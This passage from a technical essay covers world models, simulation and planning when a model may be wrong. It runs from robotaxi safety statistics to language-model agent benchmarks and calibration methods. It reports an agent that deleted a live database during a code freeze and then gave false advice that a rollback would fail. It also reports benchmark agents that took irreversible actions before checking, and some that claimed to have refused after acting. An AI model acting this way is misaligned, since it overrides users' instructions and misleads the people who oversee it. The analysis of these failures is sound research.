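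Waymo says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but this compares Waymo only with its own past record.

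Self-driving cars can fail repeatedly in rare conditions and still have a low average crash rate, because those conditions contribute little to the average. The table shows this with invented crash rates per million miles.

| | Ordinary conditions | Rare conditions | Overall, if 0.1% of miles are in rare conditions | Overall, if 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 20 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
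| Robotaxis | 2 | 100 | 2.1 | 11.8 |

The robotaxis here are about five times safer than human drivers overall but five times more dangerous in rare conditions. Their advantage disappears if those conditions become common, as they might when a company starts driving on freeways or an earthquake hits a city. Restrictions on where the cars may drive improve the average by removing difficult miles.

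Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. The 12 school-bus citations came within about seven weeks, when Waymo's cars were driving around two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The share of encounters with stopped school buses that the cars mishandled would be more useful, but Waymo's recall filing doesn't include the total number of encounters.

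Rare conditions also make it hard to verify a fix. If a car handles n independent encounters without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So a car that gets through 100 construction zones without an error could still have a failure rate of about 3%. New software can make old evidence obsolete, as the August 2025 release did for school buses.

### Simulated rare events

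Simulation can produce rare events much faster than real roads do. Some simulators use a *generative world model*, which learns from recorded driving and other video to generate what a car's sensors would detect after each action. Engineers can simulate a flood on a familiar street or add a school bus to a recorded drive, and observe how the driving software responds. Waymo introduced a simulator of this kind, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026.

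These simulators are most useful for finding failures. If a car drives past a simulated school bus, engineers can look for the same behaviour in recordings or reproduce it on a test track, without putting anyone in danger. Simulating several thousand school buses might have exposed the problem with the August 2025 release before it reached the road.

Success in simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulator can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. A generated video of a car driving through a flood may look equally convincing whether the water is 10 or 50 centimetres deep, though a real car might get through only the shallower water. If the simulator and the car's software learned from the same recordings, they may also share the same gaps. For example, if the recordings don't show police deliberately slowing traffic, the simulated police may behave just as the car's software wrongly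 predicts. A planner trained in simulation can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did with the vanishing fireballs.

Simulation also can't show how often an event happens in reality. Suppose a car fails in 2% of simulated floods. If it meets one flood in every 100,000 miles, it will fail 0.2 times per million miles, but if it meets one in every 10,000 miles, it will fail twice per million. Simulating more floods makes the 2% more precise but doesn't show how often the car will meet a real one.

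A simulator that generates only sensor data for one car would also have left out the main problem in the San Francisco blackout, the queue for remote help. A test of that problem has to include the company's staff, its communications and many cars at once. After the blackout, Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials to take part.

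## How well do language-model agents foresee the effects of their actions?

A language-model agent usually has no separate component for prediction, unlike a robotaxi, which has software for predicting what other road users will do. The model reads its instructions and the results of its earlier commands, then writes the next command, such as one that issues a refund or deletes a folder. If the command does harm, the model may have predicted its effects wrongly, skipped an easy check, or gone against an instruction it had read. A more accurate world model would prevent wrong predictions, but it wouldn't make an agent check things or follow instructions.

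### A world model hidden in the policy

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach a wide range of goals must contain a model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. The theorem applies to an agent pursuing many goals in a single, unchanging environment, whereas Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem was about agents that cope with changes to their environment.

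Each goal is either a sequence of steps, such as opening a door and eventually reaching the mailroom, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the length of its longest sequence. The agent's chance of achieving each goal up to some depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose someone wants to know how likely the mail robot is to skid when it brakes on a certain floor. They give it a goal that it can achieve either by pressing a left button and then skidding at most once in 10 braking attempts, or by pressing a right button and then skidding more than once in 10. They then repeat this with other limits on the number of skids. If the true chance of a skid is 20%, a perfect robot presses the right button when the limit is one skid and the left button when it is two. It would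 make both choices only if the chance was between about 16% and 26%. With 100 braking attempts, the limit at which it switches buttons would narrow the range to 19.6% to 20.6%.

An observer can estimate every transition probability in this way without looking inside the agent. The estimates become more accurate as n grows and δ shrinks. However, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is perfect.

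They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition. The recovered models still had a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem's guarantee is weakest in high-stakes situations, partly because it allows large relative errors for rare events. Over 100 braking attempts, a perfect robot bets on no skids whether the chance of a skid is 0.5% or zero, so its bets can't be used to distinguish the two. But the mail robot had to know whether its risk of a fall was above or below about 0.66%. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, so it doesn't apply to environments with traps.

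The theorem covers only an environment that never changes, so it doesn't show that the model would be accurate in an unfamiliar one. Richens and colleagues point out that pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. For example, the mail robot can pursue any goal in the building without knowing whether wax or darkness causes falls, as long as the two always occur together.

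The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but language-model agents see only what their tools return. In addition, it proves only that the policy contains the information, and an agent might not use that information to plan.

### Access to an exact simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested how well agents use predictions, independently of how accurate the predictions are. They let nine vision-language models, which accept both images and text, try out an action in a simulator before taking it. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, finding a location in a house, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles.

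The table gives averages over the four tasks for some of the models.

| Model | Runs in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse on average when they had the simulator. GPT-5 benefited on some tasks, including the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%. When the researchers required the models to simulate each action first, the average result fell on every task.

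In a separate test, the models answered questions about images and could use a video generator to show what would happen. GPT-5 never used the generator, most of the others rarely did, and accuracy barely changed.

The researchers used GPT-4o to help label why the simulator hurt performance in individual cases. In the agent tasks, the models often repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress. Some also misread the simulated results. In the questions about images, models tended to simulate the answer they already favoured, and a plausible video of a wrong answer could make them more confident in it. Simulating several rival answers and comparing them would be a better test.

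Part of the loss may come from the experiment's design. In the published procedure, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real one does, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer left for the task. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use a simulator better. Even so, the results show that accurate predictions don't help an agent that can't judge well when to ask for them and how to use them.

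### Losing track of the current state

An agent has to know the current state before it can predict what an action will do. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, measured how well agents track the state. Their agents kept a written record of it. At each step, the language model used this record to choose an action, then updated the record from the result. The tasks ran in a simulator, so the researchers could compare the record with the true state after every step.

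One study varied the number of things the agent had to track (the state size) and the number of conditions that each action depended on. In a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run at a state size of 5 and in none at 20 or more. In a finer scan, the drop came at a state size of about 14. Navigation and tool-use tasks showed a similar pattern, although in these the number of conditions mattered more.

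When a task requires getting every step right, a modest decline in accuracy per step can look like a sudden collapse. Over 40 steps, 99% accuracy per step gives a 67% chance of completing the task without an error, 95% gives 13% and 90% gives 1.5%. Song and Cai compare the collapse they observed to water that suddenly boils, and argue that gradually accumulating errors would produce a gradual decline, but that doesn't follow for such tasks. They also chose the puzzle as their main test partly because pilot runs had shown a large drop there.

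The paper's measurements don't support its abstract's claim that stronger models collapse later. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at a state size of about 19, later than the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger GPT-4o collapsed at about 16, and Llama 3 70B at about 10.

The researchers counted an agent's record of the state as failed once its average agreement with the true state over recent steps fell below half. Among failed runs near the point of collapse, the record failed before the agent's first invalid action in 71% to 78% of cases, and at the same step in most of the rest. The median gap was two steps. Many of the agents' bad actions were therefore reasonable responses to an outdated state.

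Such errors can enter the record when an agent stores a prediction as a fact. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, give the example of an agent that tries to open a door and assumes that it worked. The door is still closed, but the agent plans its route through the next room. Even after it fails to get through the door, it may keep relying on its prediction that the door would open.

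One paper's remedy for wrong predictions is a small neural network that learns the effects of actions from recorded transitions. If its prediction differs too much from the language model's, the language model has to reconsider before acting. In tests with GPT-4o-mini on four kinds of planning task, this cut the share of wrongly predicted states from 17.6% to 3.5%. The agent completed all the tasks with or without the network, so the errors it prevented would not have made the agent fail. The paper also reports that the method raised success from 66.8% to 83.8%, but that result comes from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. In all of these tests, the network had learned from correct transitions in the kind of environment it was tested in, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment wouldn't have such data.

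### Acting before checking

Replanning doesn't help after an action that nobody can undo, which may include cancelling a flight or making a bank transfer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents hold back from such actions when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or contradictory records, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

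Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, compared with an average of 45.7% across 17 models. The models got 80.6% of the tasks right when they should act, but only 59.1% when they should hold back. They were no more careful when an action would change something, correctly holding back in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% when the task only asked for information.

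When a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight and only then pointed out the contradiction. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have refused.

In 74% of the failures on tasks where the warning appeared only after the agent had started, a tool had returned the warning and the agent went ahead anyway. Gathering more information would therefore not have prevented most of these failures.

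Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined the steps before an action more closely in *From Evidence to Action*. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, an agent has to establish that the charge is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. A correct refund still counts as a failure if the agent didn't establish these facts first, so the failure rates overstate how often agents would do harm.

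The researchers tested five models, each with two *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools). The table gives results with the harness associated with each model. In the first test, the agent only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the second, it had to investigate and carry out one action. The last column covers only the runs in which the agent tried to act, and gives the share in which it acted too early.

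| Model | Correct judgement | Correct single action | Acted before the evidence was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% |

All five models were good at judging an action presented to them. They did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what to look up and whether they knew enough. Once they had the evidence, they nearly always carried out the action correctly.

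Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the cases. The three models they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, still acted about half the time. When the person making the request claimed to have checked the missing record, the models acted in only 14% to 23% of cases, apparently because they treated the unsupported claim as suspicious.

### Ambiguous records

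Newer models do better than earlier ones when something signals that a check is necessary. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 16 tasks that each called for an irreversible action, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched that name. They varied what the search tool revealed about the second match, and compared 36 earlier agents with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often the agents acted without asking the user.

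| Search result | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Only one record matches | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two match, and the tool shows one without comment | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two match, and the tool shows one with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two match, and the tool shows one and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two match, and the tool shows both | 20% | 0% |

When the tool gave a count of two, the newest models always opened the second record and then never acted. Most earlier agents didn't open it, although many could report the count when the researchers asked separately. More reasoning helped at least one earlier agent, gpt-oss-120b, which opened the second record in over 90% of runs at a higher reasoning setting, up from under 10%, and acted in less than 5% of runs.

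These tasks required only one more search, while SafeActBench often required several facts, so the newest models might still act too early in more complicated cases.

If every available lookup gives the same results whether one record matches or two, an agent cannot tell the two cases apart by reasoning. Zhao and colleagues prove that it must then act before asking the user equally often in both cases. The agent could always ask first, but then it would also ask when only one record matches.

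Better tools can remove this dilemma. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to an existing retail benchmark. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. With a lookup that also checked the customer's street, agents completed tasks at close to the same rate as when there was only one such customer, provided that the user knew the street and gave it truthfully.

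### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur and investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X, he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it ran a database command that deleted the live records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that rolling back to an earlier version would not restore the data. He tried a rollback anyway, and it restored the data.

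The agent disobeyed when it ran the command during the freeze, since it had the instruction and acknowledged it afterwards. It also failed to check what the command would do to live data. It is unclear whether the agent had predicted the deletion. It wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty query results, but a language model can give a plausible explanation of its behaviour that doesn't match the actual cause.

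The agent wrongly predicted that a rollback would not work. If Lemkin had believed it and given up, the loss could have become permanent. The opposite error, expecting a rollback to work when it won't, would be more dangerous before a deletion, because it makes an irreversible action look safe.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and called it unacceptable. He wrote that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, and that Replit had changed it to search that documentation. This change addresses the agent's error about rollbacks. To address its disobedience, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on the code could no longer reach live data, regardless of what it predicted or tried to do.

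## How can an agent tell that its model is wrong?

Replit put the dangerous action out of its agent's reach, but designers can't always do that. A mail robot, for example, sometimes has to brake near stairs, and its planner then needs some warning that the predicted stopping distance may be wrong. The warning is most useful before the robot acts, but at that point the robot has only its own predictions to check.

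### Disagreement before acting

An agent can train several models of the same environment, called an *ensemble*, and compare their predictions for the plan it is considering. For example, five networks might each predict how many metres the mail robot needs to stop.

| Place | Five predictions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
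| New ramp | 1.4, 1.9, 2.0, 2.6, 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.59 |

Each network can also predict how much the distance varies by chance. Suppose all five put the standard deviation of this random variation at 0.3 metres in both places. The total variance is then

(average of the networks' own variances) + (variance of their predictions),

which is 0.09 + 0.004 in the corridor and 0.09 + 0.348 on the ramp. The 0.09 is aleatoric uncertainty, and the other term estimates epistemic uncertainty.

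Chua and colleagues popularised this kind of ensemble in 2018 with PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), in which each network predicts a probability distribution over next states. According to Lutter and colleagues, the planner averages a plan's reward over the networks to avoid relying on an overly optimistic network. If a plan gains 10 extra reward by exploiting an error in one of five networks, its average reward rises by only 2.

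Averaging doesn't use disagreement as a warning, though. A plan that all five networks score at 5 has the same average as one that four networks score at 10 and the fifth at −15. Two later methods, MOPO and MOReL, subtract a penalty where uncertainty is high, so they would choose the plan the networks agree on.

Lutter and colleagues tested networks that predict distributions. All the models failed on the humanoid task, but ensembles did significantly better than single networks on every other task except balancing a pole on a cart. The simulated tasks were deterministic, so random predictions probably helped by making the models' errors harder to exploit. A higher temperature, which makes predictions more random, had the same effect for Ha and Schmidhuber's agent.

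The networks in these ensembles learned from the same recordings and differed only in their starting weights and in the order and grouping of the training examples. If the recordings contain only dry floors, and wax doesn't show up on camera, all five networks may predict that the robot will stop within 2 metres when it needs 4.

Shared errors can make networks disagree less even as the error of their average prediction rises. Suppose each of five networks has an error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the predictions also differ with a standard deviation of about 1 metre, and their average is typically off by 0.45 metres. If 90% of the error variance is common to all five, the predictions differ by only about 0.3 metres, but their average is typically off by 0.96 metres. Adding more networks of the same kind would barely reduce that error.

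### Surprise after acting

Once the agent has acted, it can compare its prediction with what its sensors report. DreamerV3 predicts a distribution over its next internal state, then revises that distribution using the new observation. The gap between the two distributions is called *surprise*, and its usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, this is

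(difference between their averages)² / 2σ².

Suppose the mail robot expects to travel 1.50 metres in the first second of braking, with σ = 0.1. An observation that moves the estimate to 1.60 gives a surprise of 0.5, while one that moves it to 1.75, as on the waxed floor, gives 3.1. By then it may be too late for the robot to stop, as it was in the narrow corridor.

High surprise also doesn't show whether the model or a sensor is at fault. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (CVPR Findings, 2026), Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues treated high surprise as a sign of faulty sensors. Their method looks for the combination of sensors that gives the lowest surprise and ignores the other sensors. A missing sensor would itself cause surprise, so they first trained the model with sensors randomly switched off.

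They tested the method in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, on stopping at a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. The car's inputs included a camera, lidar and several top-down maps. They corrupted up to five of these inputs with random noise, glare, sudden brightness changes or delays, and always left at least one intact. As more inputs failed, the ordinary DreamerV3 agent's score often fell to around zero or below. The new method's scores remained the highest and declined only mildly.

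The work of trying every combination of sensors grows exponentially with the number of sensors. A faster procedure that ranks the sensors by surprise usually performed about as well.

Delays hurt every agent, including the one that used surprise. A delayed image looks normal, so it may be harder to recognise as faulty than one washed out by glare. The test was easier than real driving in that the simulator supplied the top-down maps. A real car would have to build much of such a map from its cameras and lidar, so one broken camera could corrupt several inputs at once.

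Choosing the sensors that agree with the model is risky if the model is wrong. Suppose the mail robot's wheels slide on the wax. A sensor that counts wheel turns reports the expected 1.50 metres, while the camera correctly reports 1.75. The combination with the lowest surprise leaves out the camera, the only sensor that detected the slide.

For agents with a single sensor, the researchers measured how badly the model reconstructed each image. If the error was more than five standard deviations above its average, the agent tried a denoised version of the image. If that also failed, the agent ignored the image and continued from its predicted state until a later image passed the check. This works for brief bursts of noise, but during long ones the agent's predictions drift from reality.

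The supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* describes a test in which the agent met something new on the road, such as an accident or a blockade. An agent with no special response always failed. One that had to carry out a fallback, such as pulling over, failed in 63% of cases because the unfamiliar images had corrupted its internal state. Also filtering out those images reduced the failure rate to 7.7%. One failure in 13 runs would give the same figure, so the test may have included few runs.

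In the Cruise crash, such a filter might have discarded the side camera's images of the woman's legs, which were the best evidence against pulling over.

It is also hard to decide how large an error should trigger the alarm. If reconstruction errors followed a normal distribution, a threshold of five standard deviations above the mean would cause a false alarm about once in 3.5 million images. Without any assumption about the distribution, false alarms could affect up to one image in 26, or almost one per second for a camera that takes 20 images a second. A low threshold wouldn't reliably identify bad plans either. Maes and colleagues found that the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

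### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* sets an error bound from past cases without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose the mail robot makes nine test stops, and its predicted stopping distances are off by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11 and 20 centimetres. It wants a bound that the next error will exceed at most 20% of the time. With n past errors and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where

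k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 11 centimetres. If the next stop is like the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the ten errors. It therefore has an 80% chance of being one of the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 11 centimetres.

A stricter bound needs more test stops. With nine stops and α = 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method can't give a finite bound. The mail robot's limit for falls is a failure rate of 1 in 151, which would require at least 150 stops. With exactly 150, the bound would be the largest error among them.

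The bound can vary with the situation if the agent has a rough measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement within an ensemble. The robot subtracts the measure for each past case from the error in that case, finds the k-th smallest remainder and adds it to the measure for the new case. If that remainder is 5 centimetres, the bound is 6 + 5 = 11 centimetres in the familiar corridor and 59 + 5 = 64 centimetres on the ramp. Calibration gives the bound a known failure rate, which disagreement alone cannot guarantee.

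The guarantee requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the ten errors is equally likely. If the cleaners wax the floor after the nine test stops, the tenth error will be about 2 metres and will almost always be the largest. The calculation will still give 11 centimetres because it doesn't take the floor into account. To restore the guarantee, someone would have to notice the wax and calibrate again on waxed floors.

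A new planner can break exchangeability even when the building stays the same. Suppose the test stops came from ordinary routes, and a stronger search now picks the routes the model rates highest. Because of the optimizer's curse, errors on those routes tend to be larger than those in the calibration set.

### From detection to repair

An agent that detects a mismatch between its model and its observations still has to work out what to change. Hydra, a planning framework that Mohan, Stern and colleagues described in 2023, searches for a specific change to the model that would explain the unexpected observations. Its models are written in PDDL+, a planning language that covers both discrete actions and continuous processes such as falling. These models contain explicit quantities, such as the strength of gravity, that a program can adjust one at a time.

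Hydra uses its model to simulate the actions it has just taken and measures the distance between the simulated and observed states. It combines these distances into an inconsistency score, which gives less weight to later states because errors accumulate. If the score is too high, Hydra searches through possible edits to the model, each of which raises or lowers one quantity by a fixed step. It runs the same actions through each edited model and prefers small changes that bring the score down. The planner then uses the repaired model.

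Suppose the mail robot brakes from 2 metres per second. In its model, the robot slows by 1 metre per second every second, so the predicted distance is 1.5 metres after one second and 2 metres after two. On the waxed floor, the robot travels 1.75 and 3 metres. The table shows a simplified score, the unweighted average of the two distances.

| Edit to the model | Predicted distances | Average error |
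|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 m, 2 m | 0.625 m |
| Deceleration lowered to 0.75 | 1.625 m, 2.5 m | 0.313 m |
| Deceleration lowered to 0.5 | 1.75 m, 3 m | 0 m |
| Starting speed raised to 2.5 m/s | 2 m, 3 m | 0.125 m |

The correct edit fits perfectly here, but with noisy measurements the wrong starting speed might fit about as well. The robot would then base its next plan on a false explanation. A few more observations, or a reliable speedometer, would rule that explanation out.

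The researchers applied Hydra to a harder version of balancing a pole on a cart, to Science Birds, a slingshot game about knocking down structures, and to a crafting task in Minecraft. In related work on pole balancing, they reported that this kind of repair adapted quickly to some changes in the physics and produced edits that people could interpret. The search can only find changes that its list of edits covers. It could adjust the robot's braking strength after the floor is waxed, but without a variable for wax it couldn't predict which floors would be slippery.

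### Is the model or the planner at fault?

Hydra's repair assumes that the model is at fault. But a bad result can also come from a planner that fails to find good options. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2026, under review) proves that an agent may be unable to tell these two causes apart, however long it runs.

They divide the loss into two parts by asking how well the same planner would do with a perfect model. The planner's part is

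(value of the best policy) − (value of the planner's choice with a perfect model),

and the model's part is

(value of the planner's choice with a perfect model) − (value of its actual choice).

The model's part can be negative, because a wrong model may happen to steer a poor planner towards a good action.

The proof uses an environment with three actions, like three doors in front of the mail robot. Getting through a door earns 10. The robot's model predicts that all three doors are locked. Its planner compares only doors A and B, and chooses A when they look equally good. A is actually locked and C is open, so the robot tries A every day and earns 10 less than it would under the best policy.

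If B is open, a perfect model would have led the planner to it, so the model caused the entire loss. If B is locked, even a perfect model would have left the robot at A, so the planner caused the entire loss by never considering C. The robot's records are identical in both cases, and the model's only tested prediction, that A is locked, is correct. Any estimate of the planner's share of the loss must therefore be off by at least 5 on average in one of the cases, even if the investigator knows exactly how the planner works and what the model predicts.

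The robot would find out by trying door B. If B opened only some of the time, the robot would need repeated trials to estimate how much of the loss was due to the model. Zhu and colleagues checked this on 400 pairs of small simulated environments that differed only in an untried action. They identified the cause correctly 50% of the time from the existing records, as expected from guessing, and every time with enough targeted trials.

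Such trials may be too risky for an agent on the stairs. If a simulator is available, researchers can safely get the same information by giving the planner true outcomes, as Zhang and Li did in PointMaze and Push-T.

### Acting when the advantage exceeds the error

Because the cause of a failure may remain unknown, *Dual-Frontier* proposes a rule for deciding whether to rely on a particular prediction. The agent has a reference policy, such as always taking the long route, and the model suggests an alternative. The agent switches only if

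S − B − ξ > 0.

S is the alternative's predicted advantage, B is a bound on the model's error about that advantage, and ξ allows for the noise from estimating S with a limited number of simulated runs. If S exceeds ξ but an error as large as B could cancel the remaining advantage, the agent keeps the reference policy and gathers evidence about the model. If S is no larger than ξ, there is no clear predicted benefit to investigate.

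When the mail robot underestimated its fall risk, its model predicted that the short route would be better than the long one by 66, but it was actually worse by 103. Any valid B would therefore be at least 66 + 103 = 169, so the robot would stay on the long route. A much less accurate model could still justify a switch if the predicted advantage were large enough.

The agent can obtain B by conformal calibration. If B fails with probability at most α and ξ with probability at most δ, the chance that the agent switches to an alternative with no real advantage is at most α + δ. As Zhu and colleagues state, this is a share of all requests, including those where the agent doesn't switch. If α + δ is 5% and the agent switches in 10% of cases, up to half of its switches could be mistakes. This matters most for an agent that rarely departs from its reference policy, since the chance that a given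 departure is a mistake could then be far higher than 5%.

Confirming a small advantage takes many trials. Zhu and colleagues proved that the number needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so halving the advantage quadruples the number of trials. In their lower bound, an agent must find out whether an action succeeds slightly more or less than half the time. It needs at least about 1,660 trials to distinguish a 51% success rate from 49% with a 5% chance of error either way.

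One set of trials can serve many decisions if it bounds the model's error for every state and action at once. In a small example, 664 shared trials covered 200 decisions, while testing the model afresh for each decision would have taken 350,400 trials. This approach requires that the agent can sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, and that the environment does not change in the meantime.

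In simulated environments with 16 states and four actions, accepting every change that the model rated as an improvement caused harm in 5.1% of 11,520 requests. The new rule reduced this rate to 0.3% and still produced an overall gain. When there was little evidence, though, the strictest version of the rule sometimes allowed no changes.

### Results for tool use

Zhu and colleagues also applied the rule to language-model agents that call software functions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B first wrote a function call. Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model trained to predict the effects of actions, then proposed a revised call and predicted its consequences. The rule determined which call to use. The researchers calibrated the rule on 20% of the requests in each of three benchmarks (BFCL v4, API-Bank and NexusRaven) and tested it on the rest.

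The table gives the reported success rates, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| When the agent accepts a revision | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| When the world model is confident | 68.7% | 72.5% |
| When its repeated outputs agree | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| When the predicted risk is low | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| Under the Dual-Frontier rule | 91.6% | 92.0% |

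Most of the improvement for Llama didn't depend on the error bounds. Accepting any revision with a positive predicted advantage gave 84.6%. Subtracting only ξ raised this to 87.3%, and subtracting both ξ and B raised it to 91.6%.

However, some of the paper's numbers contradict each other. On BFCL v4 with Llama, always accepting the revision succeeded on 22.5% of requests. The Dual-Frontier rule accepted the same revisions on 55.6% of requests and kept the original call on the other 44.4%. If every original call it kept was correct, its success rate would be at most 22.5% + 44.4% = 66.9%, but the paper reports 78.1%. Qwen3-8B's result on the same benchmark is also impossibly high.

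The confidence rule has the same problem as the new rule. With Llama on BFCL v4, it accepted 99.5% of revisions, so its success rate should be within half a point of 22.5%, but the paper reports 35.1%. The tables may contain a mistake, or the methods may not have used the same revisions, although the paper says they did. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the tool-use results are weak evidence for the new rule.

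The paper also gives average success rates of 84.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 72.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 77.4% for GLM-5.3-Flash. These seem to be results without a world model, since the paper lists no acceptance rule for them. Both smaller models had higher reported averages with the Dual-Frontier rule, but all three frontier models scored higher than both on BFCL v4. The comparison doesn't show whether a frontier model would benefit from the rule.

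Even correct numbers would provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations. The calibration and test requests came from the same benchmarks, so they are plausibly exchangeable, but exchangeability may not hold when an agent encounters a new tool after deployment.

### A variable that has never mattered

Two environments can match in everything an agent has observed and still differ in what happens next. Every monitor described here uses only the agent's models and observations, so it must give the same reading in both. The three doors example involves an action the agent has never tried, but the problem can also arise with an action it has taken thousands of times.

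Suppose the mail robot's brakes lose half their strength when wet, and the building has never had a leak. After 10,000 stops on dry floors, the networks in its ensemble agree, surprise is low and the calibrated error bound is a few centimetres. Hydra would find nothing to repair, and the Dual-Frontier rule could approve a route past the stairs with a comfortable margin. All of these results would be the same if water had no effect on the brakes, so the robot can't use them to detect the problem.

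Wheel wear, which the robot's model also left out, is easier to detect because the wheels were worn only on some days. The robot would have slipped more often on the days when they were worn, and a monitor could detect that pattern without identifying its cause. Water produces no such pattern before the first leak. An engineer who knows how brakes behave could add water to the model in advance, or pour some on the floor well away from the stairs and see how far the robot slides.

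## What can be guaranteed about a plan when the model may be wrong?

An engineer who adds water to the mail robot's model before the first leak doesn't know exactly how much it will weaken the brakes, but she can give a range, and the planner can look for a plan that works across all of it. Most guarantees about planning with an imperfect model similarly limit the loss without requiring an exact model. They depend on a weaker assumption, and the agent usually gives up some reward for the guarantee.

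### Planning for the worst case

Suppose an agent can take a sure 10 or a gamble that yields 12 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. If the chance of success is p, the gamble yields 12p − 100(1 − p) = 112p − 100 on average. That is 10.88 at p = 99% and 6.4 at p = 95%, and it exceeds the sure 10 only when p is above about 98.2%. An ordinary planner whose best estimate is 99% takes the gamble. A *robust* planner that considers anything from 95% to 99% possible judges the gamble by its worst average, 6.4, and takes the sure 10. Compared with gambling, the robust planner gets 0.88 less on average if the true figure is 99% and 3.6 more if it is 95%.

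In a *robust Markov decision process*, each state s and action a has a set P(s, a) of possible transition probabilities instead of a single estimate. The planner solves

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation with an extra step in which an imaginary opponent sees the agent's action and then picks the worst probabilities in the set. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proves that the equation gives the best worst-case plan under a condition explained below. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) reports that, for some natural choices of set, solving the equation takes hardly more computation than ordinary planning. In that paper's path-planning example, the robust strategy had a much better worst-case travel time even with a crude guess at the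 amount of uncertainty.

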